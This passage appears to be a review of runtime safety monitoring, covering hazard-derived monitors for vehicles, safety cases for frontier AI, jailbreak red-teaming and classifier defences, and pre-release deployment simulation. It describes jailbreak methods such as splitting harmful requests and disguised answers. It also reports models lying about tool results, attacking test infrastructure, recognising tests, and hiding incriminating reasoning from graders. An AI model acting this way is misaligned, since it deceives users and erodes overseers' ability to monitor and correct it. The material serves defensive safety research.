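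The cause therefore determines both what to monitor and where. The analysis also identifies the conditions in which a command is unsafe. Braking 30 metres before an obstacle may be early enough on a dry road but too late on snow, so a monitor that checks only whether the car brakes could miss the danger.

Gautham and colleagues tested the monitors by injecting faults into a simulation. In the first test, the car braked but the status signal did not change, so the speed controller kept accelerating. After 4 seconds the car was 1.9 metres from the object ahead, closer than the minimum safe distance of 2.4 metres. The monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before then. The other two monitors raised no alarm, because the messages arrived on time and the speed controller responded correctly to the signal it received.

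In the second test, an attacker sent extra messages over the car's internal network, which delayed the distance and speed data going to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the attack first. A monitor at the braking controller detected it later, because the car was not slowing down even though it no longer had enough time to stop.

These results support placing monitors close to the likely causes. The second test also shows that a monitor elsewhere can serve as a backup, though with less time to respond. But Gautham and colleagues injected faults that their own analysis had predicted, so the tests cannot show how many faults the analysis missed. The study also gives no false alarm rate.

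### Estimates that change with the conditions

Hazard analysis can also show how much each condition matters. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts with a hazard for a self-parking car, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. It traces the hazard's causes in a fault tree, a diagram of the event combinations that lead to the hazard, and links those events to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light, sun angle and speed. Fault trees can also help engineers decide which monitors to build first.

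They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a set of variables with tables showing how the probability of each one depends on others. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in rain. Before the car checks the weather, the estimated miss rate is 3.6%. When a sensor detects rain, the estimate rises to 10%, even if the detector's confidence in its output hasn't changed. The full network also accounts for the detector's uncertainty, how well the training data covered the relevant situations, and how thorough the tests were.

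The quality of the result depends on the quality of the tables. Experts fill in most of them at first and can refine them later with data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a driving simulator and produced confidence values as the weather changed, but they report no figures on whether low confidence predicted failures.

They also let a program learn the limits of the operational design domain from simulated drives. The published rules contradict each other. In otherwise identical conditions, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain, so a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry day is both inside and outside. Engineers need to review such learned limits before using them as triggers.

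In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, NASA researchers Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues started from estimates already in a safety case. The paper describes rovers that calculate their position from a noisy sensor. Two safeguards are supposed to remove large errors before they affect the calculation, and the team initially estimated that each would catch 99% of them. They wrote the related requirements in a restricted form of English, and software translated these into monitors that send their results to the ground station.

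In a test with one rover, the monitor's count of invalid position changes rose when the position estimates became unreasonable. Such a count can show that errors are more common than expected, but it cannot confirm that the safeguards catch 99% of them. If the safeguards catch 198 errors, a monitor that records only caught errors would report 198 whether they missed 2 or 200. To check the 99% estimate, the team would need an independent record of the rover's position. The ground station also does not yet pass its results to the safety case automatically.

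### A language model said to lack a dangerous ability

Developers of large AI models can use the same procedure. Proposed safety cases often include an inability argument, which is the claim that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards because it lacks the ability.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a safety argument about cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the model does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer cannot test this directly on real power stations, so it tests the model on hacking exercises and argues that a model that fails them would also fail at the real task.

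*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what is needed to argue that a model is incapable of causing harm. The testers must have drawn out the model's full ability, for example by training it on the test exercises. They must also be good enough, compared with users, at finding ways to cause harm. The argument must allow for the possibility that users may later build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, plan and try again. The model must also remain incapable even if someone modifies it after release.

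The following monitors are hypothetical. Suppose the model solves 12 of 50 exercises, an apprentice solves 20, and the developer expects improvements in tools over a year to help the model solve at most 4 more.

| Assumption | Counter-evidence | Signal | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | A better method that already existed at release | Reports from outside researchers, and monthly repeats of the exercises with the best known methods | 16 exercises solved |
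| Users have no stronger tools than the developer allowed for | New scaffolding that makes the model more capable | Repeats of the exercises with each major new tool | 16 exercises solved, or one year since release |
| The model is unchanged | A different or further trained model in use | A digital fingerprint of the model, a list of its connected tools, and a log of further training | Any version without its own test results |

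The response to each trigger could be to restrict the model's use for hacking tasks, repeat the full evaluation and revise the safety case.

The trigger of 16 comes from the developer's forecast and is still 4 below the apprentice's score. If a new tool raises the model's score to 16 after five months, it has used up its allowance for the year, and a trigger based only on the date would fire seven months late.

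The first two rows share a threshold, but after an alarm it matters which one applies. If a new tool produced the higher score, the developer's forecast was wrong. If the score came from a method that was available at release, the testers missed something, and their results for other dangerous abilities also need checking.

The first row is probably the weakest of the three. An attacker who finds a better method has no reason to report it, so a lack of reports means little. The developer could also search its logs for hacking tasks that the model completed but should not have been able to. A classifier that counts requests for hacking help measures demand for the ability, but only a completed task is evidence that the model has it.

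The third assumption is easy to check while the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download and modify, nobody can monitor every copy. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer cannot effectively withdraw such a model either, so the safety case may need to cover more of what could happen.

An inability argument stops working once a model has the ability. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move on to control arguments, which claim that safeguards would prevent a capable model from causing harm. If a monitor is one of those safeguards, the counter-evidence would include a user or a model getting past it. The developer then needs another way to detect this, such as regular tests that try to evade the monitor, or reports of harm.

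### Are safety cases for AI models detailed enough?

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, come closest to stating a trigger. Their sketch of an inability argument allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training, with an allowance based on 10% of the original training compute. Once these allowances run out, the developer must prepare a new safety case. An engineer could turn these limits into monitors fairly easily, though someone would still have to decide how to measure a year's worth of improvement. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be enough for a real system.

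The broader claims are harder to turn into triggers. In the car example, the trigger came from a numerical requirement, but Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave "unacceptable cyber risk" without a number because they think nobody can reliably evaluate one at present. This seems honest, but the triggers then have to come from lower in the argument, such as from scores on exercises. Those triggers are only as meaningful as the link between the exercises and real attacks.

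In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with those in established safety engineering, and criticise the AI versions for concentrating on the decision to release a model and paying too little attention to development, operation and hazard analysis. One of their examples is a safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, which includes the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on evidence that the developer will monitor for new threats, revise the safety case and respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, without an argument to connect them.

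The objection matters for monitoring because a claim like "the developer monitors adequately" gives an engineer little idea of what counter-evidence to look for. A fuller argument might claim that the developer would learn of a new type of attack within 30 days, that it could cut off the attackers within one more day, and that society could tolerate 31 days of such attacks. An engineer can challenge each of these claims. For example, an attack that went unnoticed for 60 days would disprove the first, and a practice drill could test the second before any attack happens.

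The focus on release also leaves out assumptions made earlier in development. Suppose a developer tries to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing relevant documents from its training data. If the model later answers detailed questions about them, the filter may have failed, and other models trained on the same data need checking too. A safety case that begins with the finished model's test scores gives no reason to check those other models.

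Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that divides the control of each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment stages. This gives monitoring a definite place in the argument, but their example is basic, and they do not work out signals or triggers for it. For now, an engineer can use published safety cases for AI models to identify which assumptions to monitor, but still has to work out most of the thresholds, deadlines and responses.

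## How are failures found by simulation and red-teaming turned into monitors?

Monitors derived from a safety case can cover only the dangers that someone thought to write down. Simulation and red-teaming also find failures that nobody expected, such as TaxiNet's failure at the runway intersection. Developers usually try to fix these failures by retraining first, but some remain. They can then use the failed tests as examples to train a monitor, which is useful only if it also detects failures that differ somewhat from those examples.

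### Learning a monitor from simulated runs

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, built a monitor of this kind for TaxiNet. They used data from 500 simulated runs covering much the same range of times, weather and starting positions as Fremont and colleagues used. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there.

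A simulator records facts that no instrument on a real aircraft measures, so the first step is to discard whatever the monitor could not reliably observe in operation. Torfah and colleagues kept the weather, the time of day, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. They suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's own estimates, so that the monitor does not share the network's errors.

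Next, they cut each run into short segments and labelled each segment by what happened afterwards, because the monitor has to warn in advance. For TaxiNet, they skipped five time steps after each segment and looked at the following ten. If the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of those ten steps, they labelled the segment safe. For example, if the aircraft is on the centreline at step 20 but too far from it in steps 28 to 33, the segment ending at step 20 is labelled unsafe. The five-step gap gives the fallback time to act, and brief deviations don't make a segment unsafe under the eight-out-of-ten rule.

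Under partial observability, two segments can give the monitor identical observations even though only one ends in failure. Engineers can label both unsafe, which leads to many false alarms, or let the learning method weigh the conflicting examples.

The last step is to train the monitor, here a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether it is past noon. Even a coarse division of the time, clouds, rain, starting position and skid marks gives 6,144 combinations, so the tree had to generalise from the 500 simulations. Torfah and colleagues set the training weights to favour false alarms over missed dangers.

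The first monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather. In those conditions the aircraft left the runway in most simulations, because its own shadow caused the network to make errors. On very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow, the monitor raised far fewer alarms. The monitor had no input for shadows, but the time and the cloud cover were enough to predict them.

The team then ran new simulations with the monitor on. In many of them, the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. More training on the same inputs would not have helped much, since the marks are there in any weather. The team gave the monitor information about skid marks and a history of ten time steps. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps over the marks and switched to a fallback controller, which steered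 the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again once the aircraft had passed the marks.

Tutorial slides by Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), also titled *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, list the aircraft's current position as the added input. Position is easy to measure, but a monitor that has learned where the marks lie on one runway would need retraining for another. The experiment shows that the loop can find and fix a blind spot, but not how reliable the final monitor is, because Torfah and colleagues describe example runs and give no rates of missed failures or false alarms.

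### When more examples make the monitor worse

In a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) trained a decision tree as a monitor to predict when a simulated car would hit a parked one. The monitor receives the distances from the moving car's two front corners to the parked car, how fast those distances are shrinking, and the steering angle. It uses the last five time steps to predict whether the cars will collide one second later, and the car brakes if the monitor raises an alarm. In each of 50 cycles, Cluitmans ran 2,000 new simulations, added the cases the monitor had got wrong to the training data, and trained a new tree.

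In the easiest scenario, the monitor also received data on whether the two cars were in the same lane, and the simulation guaranteed that they would crash if, and only if, they were. One question was enough, and there were no collisions. In the second scenario, without that input, the collision rate fell to almost zero after about 20 cycles while the alarm rate stayed fairly stable. Every collision followed a late alarm, so braking worked whenever the warning came in time.

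In the hardest scenario, the car had to pull out of a parking space behind the parked car. Collisions were rare, but in some of the later cycles nearly 100% of runs contained an alarm. In those cycles the car was safe mostly because it hardly drove, which a team tracking only collisions would have missed. Cluitmans thinks the tree overfitted the violations in its training data, and considers the monitor better near the start of the process than at the end.

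Cluitmans could not count false alarms directly because once the car brakes, nobody can see whether it would have crashed. Repeating the run without the monitor would not show this either, because the random events would differ. Any monitor that intervenes creates this problem. One solution is to run the monitor in shadow mode, where it records alarms without acting on them, but this is acceptable only if another safeguard is in place.

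### From a red-team finding to a blocked answer

Red-teamers who test language models look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous field, so someone without expertise could use it to get help with one step after another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains monitors against such attacks.

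The process starts with a written policy, called a constitution. It lists restricted content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers in every category. Software translates and rephrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them. Another program uses descriptions of such techniques to generate new attacks.

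A developer can therefore use a red-team finding in two ways. If red-teamers obtain a kind of dangerous information that the policy does not mention, the developer adds a category for it. If they find a new way to disguise requests, the developer can apply that disguise to examples from every category, so one finding can produce thousands of training examples. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would learn to block too much ordinary science.

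Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One checks what the user writes. The other checks each token (a word or part of one) of the model's answer as the model produces it, and estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that likelihood exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer midway.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with human attackers. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. They had to get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that met this standard on all ten questions.

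However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable in a product. The test also exposed an error in the software around the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had flagged the answer, and the error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. This is a reason to red-team the software that acts on a monitor's flags as well as the monitor itself.

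An improved version, trained on a policy for chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both increases are far smaller than the prototype's, but human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype. The evidence for the improved version comes from automated tests and replays of old attacks.

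### What the next round of attacks changed

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had found two ways past classifiers of this design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text. Others got the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the question. Both methods can make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. But Cunningham and colleagues think the difference between those two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

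Like the first TaxiNet monitor, the output classifier lacked the information it needed in its input. Anthropic replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The team found that its existing input classifier already did this well without special training, so the main change was the text the classifier received.

Reading everything with a larger classifier takes more compute, so the team then split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system combines the scores from both stages to decide whether to block.

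The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Compute use is relative to that of the old pair of classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
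| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in cost is large and easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05%, measured in shadow mode over a month of traffic, with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%.

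The evidence on robustness is limited, even with 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, that many attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. The final system had one, so the data can't show which of the two is better. Even at the old pair's rate, the expected number would be only 3.7. The amount of red-teaming also differed between the systems, and the team changed the questions and payments during the testing.

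All these figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They may not apply to cyberattacks, where a request to find a weakness in a program can come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it. It will be harder to separate the two with a policy based on content alone.

### Detectors for harm that no single answer shows

Blocking suits cases where one answer can do damage, but psychological harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may develop over many conversations and depends on user circumstances that the developer can't see. In the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore monitor the model's behaviour instead of trying to detect harm. They chose eight behaviours that earlier research links to harm. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. In the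 other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a replacement for human relationships, promises unconditional agreement, or helps the user violate someone's privacy.

The process for turning a policy into a detector resembles Anthropic's. Software used a written definition of each behaviour to generate 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios meant to provoke that behaviour, then ran them on several language models. A language model judged each response three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 responses with about 374,000 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. On a selected sample, the labels agreed with a human annotator's 92.4% of the time.

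The best detector again had two stages, a simple classifier that picks out candidates and a language model that confirms or rejects them. On responses the human had labelled, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the true cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. On a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the first stage cut calls to the language model by 97.1% compared with judging every response directly.

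A single detection means little, but detections clustered in conversations from people who had shown signs of delusion. After a behaviour appeared, it was roughly 4 to 7 times as likely as usual to appear in the model's next response. A trigger could therefore require several detections in one conversation. Akpinar and colleagues do not specify what should happen when the trigger fires, and they warn against using detections to judge individual users.

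The main stated limitation is that nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm. The list of eight behaviours is also incomplete, one person supplied all the human labels, and some behaviours were rare in the test data. For real conversations, the team checked some of the detections but did not look for missed cases, so the share of true cases found there is unknown.

The two-stage detector may miss some cases in role-play, which the team left out of the training data. On conversations with a companion chatbot, the language model used alone flagged 26.7% of responses as claiming a physical body, far more than the trained classifiers did. Most of those responses contained stage directions of the kind common in role-play. The language model may have mistaken fiction for literal claims, or the classifiers may have missed real cases because they weren't trained on such language. If the classifiers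 were wrong, the two-stage detector misses the same cases, because its second stage only checks responses that the first stage flags.

### Do these monitors catch failures that nobody found?

A classifier could learn to recognise only the attacks in its training data. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 attack attempts from techniques and text changes kept out of training, including some new jailbreaks. The system refused more than 95% of these attempts with the improved classifiers, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

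This is good evidence that the classifiers learned more than a list of attacks. A likely reason is that the policy describes forbidden content, which most attacks have to produce however the attacker phrases the request. But the test was somewhat favourable to the classifiers. All the attempts targeted ten chemical weapons questions that the team had chosen in advance. The team also set the classifiers' thresholds using its collection of jailbreaks, and if that collection included the held-out attempts, the 95% is slightly too high.

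Cunningham and colleagues held out red-teamers instead of techniques, testing their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose work had never gone into training. Around 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past the probe. The share of working attacks that got past it was probably well above 1.4%, because many red-team attempts fail even without a monitor. In a sample of prompts from the earlier programme, only about 16% produced a harmful answer from a model with no safety training.

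Neither test measures what a determined attacker can do, because real attackers keep trying methods until they find one the monitor misses, rather than choosing them at random. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If one group of testers fails to find an attack, that is some evidence that it is hard to find, but it doesn't show that no attack exists.

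Defenders of this approach can reply that a monitor does not need to anticipate every attack, because the developer can update the policy, generate new examples and retrain when someone finds a new one. Sharma and colleagues support part of this reply. They used the same method with a new policy to build classifiers for a different set of topics, and they found that detection generally improved as they added more training data and more kinds of text changes. In practice, the delay between the first use of an attack and the release of a classifier that blocks it matters because the model is exposed for that whole period, and retraining cannot start until someone notices the attack.

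Retraining also works only if the monitor's inputs contain the necessary information. New examples can train a classifier to recognise content disguised in an unfamiliar way, but they can't train a classifier that receives only outputs to judge an answer whose meaning depends on the question. TaxiNet's first monitor could not have learned to detect skid marks, because its weather inputs contained no information about them. After a missed failure, an engineer should first check whether a person who saw only the monitor's inputs could have recognised it. If not, the monitor needs another signal.

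A monitor that raises an alarm whenever an input looks unlike the training data, whatever the cause, can miss failures because a system can make mistakes on familiar inputs. It can also raise alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the system handles correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore argues against judging monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, since excellent scores can give a false impression of safety. In its experiments, these scores did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. A better measure is how many of the system's wrong outputs the monitor stops.

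A second monitor with different inputs seems more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. A developer could also have people review a sample of the exchanges on which the two disagree, since some may be failures that no red-teamer has found. This review would reduce users' privacy. Akpinar and colleagues suggest validating detectors on synthetic and public conversations so that staff do not routinely read users' chats, but a synthetic dataset can have the same gaps as the detector's training data.

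Developers can estimate the problem before release by leaving out a whole family of failures, training the monitor on the rest and measuring how much of the missing family it detects. They could leave out all skid-mark failures for TaxiNet, or all attacks that split up a request for a chatbot. Repeating this for each family shows which kinds of failure the monitor can detect without having trained on them. Because these families contain only failures that someone has already found, the results probably overestimate how well the monitor will detect new kinds.

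### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model that connects the number of successful jailbreaks to the harm an AI could do, which the count alone does not show. They treat a dangerous project as a series of steps that each require the AI's help. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. For a ten-step project, the chance of detailed answers throughout is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They conclude that for long projects the classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude, but they stress that the model is only illustrative.

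The calculation assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because an attack that works on one question works on most others. If it raised the chance of success at each step to 95%, the chance of getting ten detailed answers would be about 60%, a hundred times the original estimate. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether a universal jailbreak exists and how long it stays usable.

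This also suggests how a developer could keep updating the estimate after release. The inputs would be how many hours skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak, how many days the developer needs to block it, and how many people are trying to find one. The first two can come from continued red-teaming and the developer's own records. If testers needed 100 hours last quarter and 20 hours this quarter, the estimated risk should rise even if the classifiers have not raised more alarms than usual. The number of people trying is harder to obtain, because logs of blocked requests show only the attackers the classifiers detected.

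## Can test results forecast how often failures will occur, and can monitors check the forecast?

A successful jailbreak proves that a failure can happen, but to set a trigger, a developer also needs to know how often it will happen in ordinary use. Suppose the developer runs a new model on 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures. As with the 3,000 failure-free runs in the first section, this only sets an upper limit on the true rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*, or 3 per 100,000 here.

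Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) does the same calculation in reverse, finding that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

If the released model then has 10 million conversations, the bound allows up to 300 failures. That many may be tolerable if the failures are overconfident answers about films, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon. After the first 1% of these conversations, a monitor that checks all of them will have covered more than the test did, so real use soon becomes the better evidence.

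The bound also holds only if the test resembles actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted very difficult hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking the test's own infrastructure. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test planted only two such targets, in one kind of task. More runs of the same test would lower the statistical bound but still wouldn't show how Astra behaves elsewhere. The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, a clean result on 100,000 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 per 100,000 instead of 3.

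### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The most direct way to make a test resemble use is to take it from use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. **Sample real conversations.** The team picks user messages at random from recent traffic with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
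2. **Generate the next response.** The unreleased model answers in place of the old one.
3. **Look for new problems.** An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Forecast the rates.** The team fixes the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the same grader with the same instructions runs on the new model's real traffic.

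The fifth step makes the forecast useful for monitoring. As with the counts of missed pedestrians, using the same imperfect check before and after release cancels much of the check's error.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and misaligned actions, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

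Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind test; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### How good were the forecasts?

It is easiest to forecast whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction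 of 84% of such changes.

The gap is large, but it comes from only 13 cases, and three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. That test recorded no extremist responses from any of the models, so it could not show which model was worse. It predicted no change each time, while the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18.

Forecasting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

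| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately. A forecast that the old rate would continue would have missed a threefold rise. But the old rate was the better forecast for fabricated facts, and the simulation did not beat it on average over all 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

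The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A team that dropped its monitor for calculator hacking because of the forecast would have missed the increase.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software generating the simulated responses differed too much from the software that serves users, and says it has since fixed this.

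Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the outcomes, both of which had favoured the simulation. With the mistakes corrected, the simulation still forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did, but the team no longer treats that result as a confirmed prediction.

### Using the forecasts in later releases

A developer can measure the environment's error before a release by simulating the old model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this check with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To reduce the effect of that error on its forecasts, OpenAI compared the simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's real traffic.

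The comparison predicted that sexual content that breaks the rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. If 20 categories had not changed, about two would still show a significant change. This is acceptable for deciding what to watch after release, because watching a category does little harm if the change turns out to be noise.

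The card also shows how easily the fifth step can fail. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not validate them fairly because it had since changed the simulation so much. Keeping a frozen copy of the old grader and running it on a sample of new traffic would avoid part of this problem. OpenAI did have a rough check for its internal coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and monitoring of internal use found an increase of similar size.

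### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, every forecast of its failure rate from those tests will be too low, and a larger sample will not correct this.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

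Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of the conventional alignment tests, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real traffic. Third, they looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model's behaviour. Its rate was 62% to 76% in the alignment tests and 0.12% in real traffic. On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

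This is probably the strongest argument for replaying real conversations, and the problem it addresses has become more pressing. The news outlet Transformer reported that Apollo Research, a safety lab, said the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests. However, two of the three measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would not detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

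The same dependence affects the forecasts for misaligned actions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader judged misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and the Astra system card reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. As in Google's training run, some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see, and a monitor with the same grader would seem to confirm the forecast. The check should also include evidence from outcomes, such as deleted files or user complaints.

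### What replayed conversations leave out

Replayed conversations contain only what people have already asked, so they miss the new uses that arise when a model comes with a new tool or is so much better that people trust it with different work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover such a jump. They also left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and API traffic, so the forecasts apply best to ordinary ChatGPT use. For each of these exclusions, an engineer could monitor how much of the new model's traffic falls outside the simulation. If 2% of conversations in the sample used a certain tool and 20% do a month after release, the forecast needs to be redone.

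Agents are difficult to replay even when the old tasks are representative. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. When this simulator had little information, a third model mistook its records for real ones only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the third model could not tell simulated records from real ones. In the later simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%.

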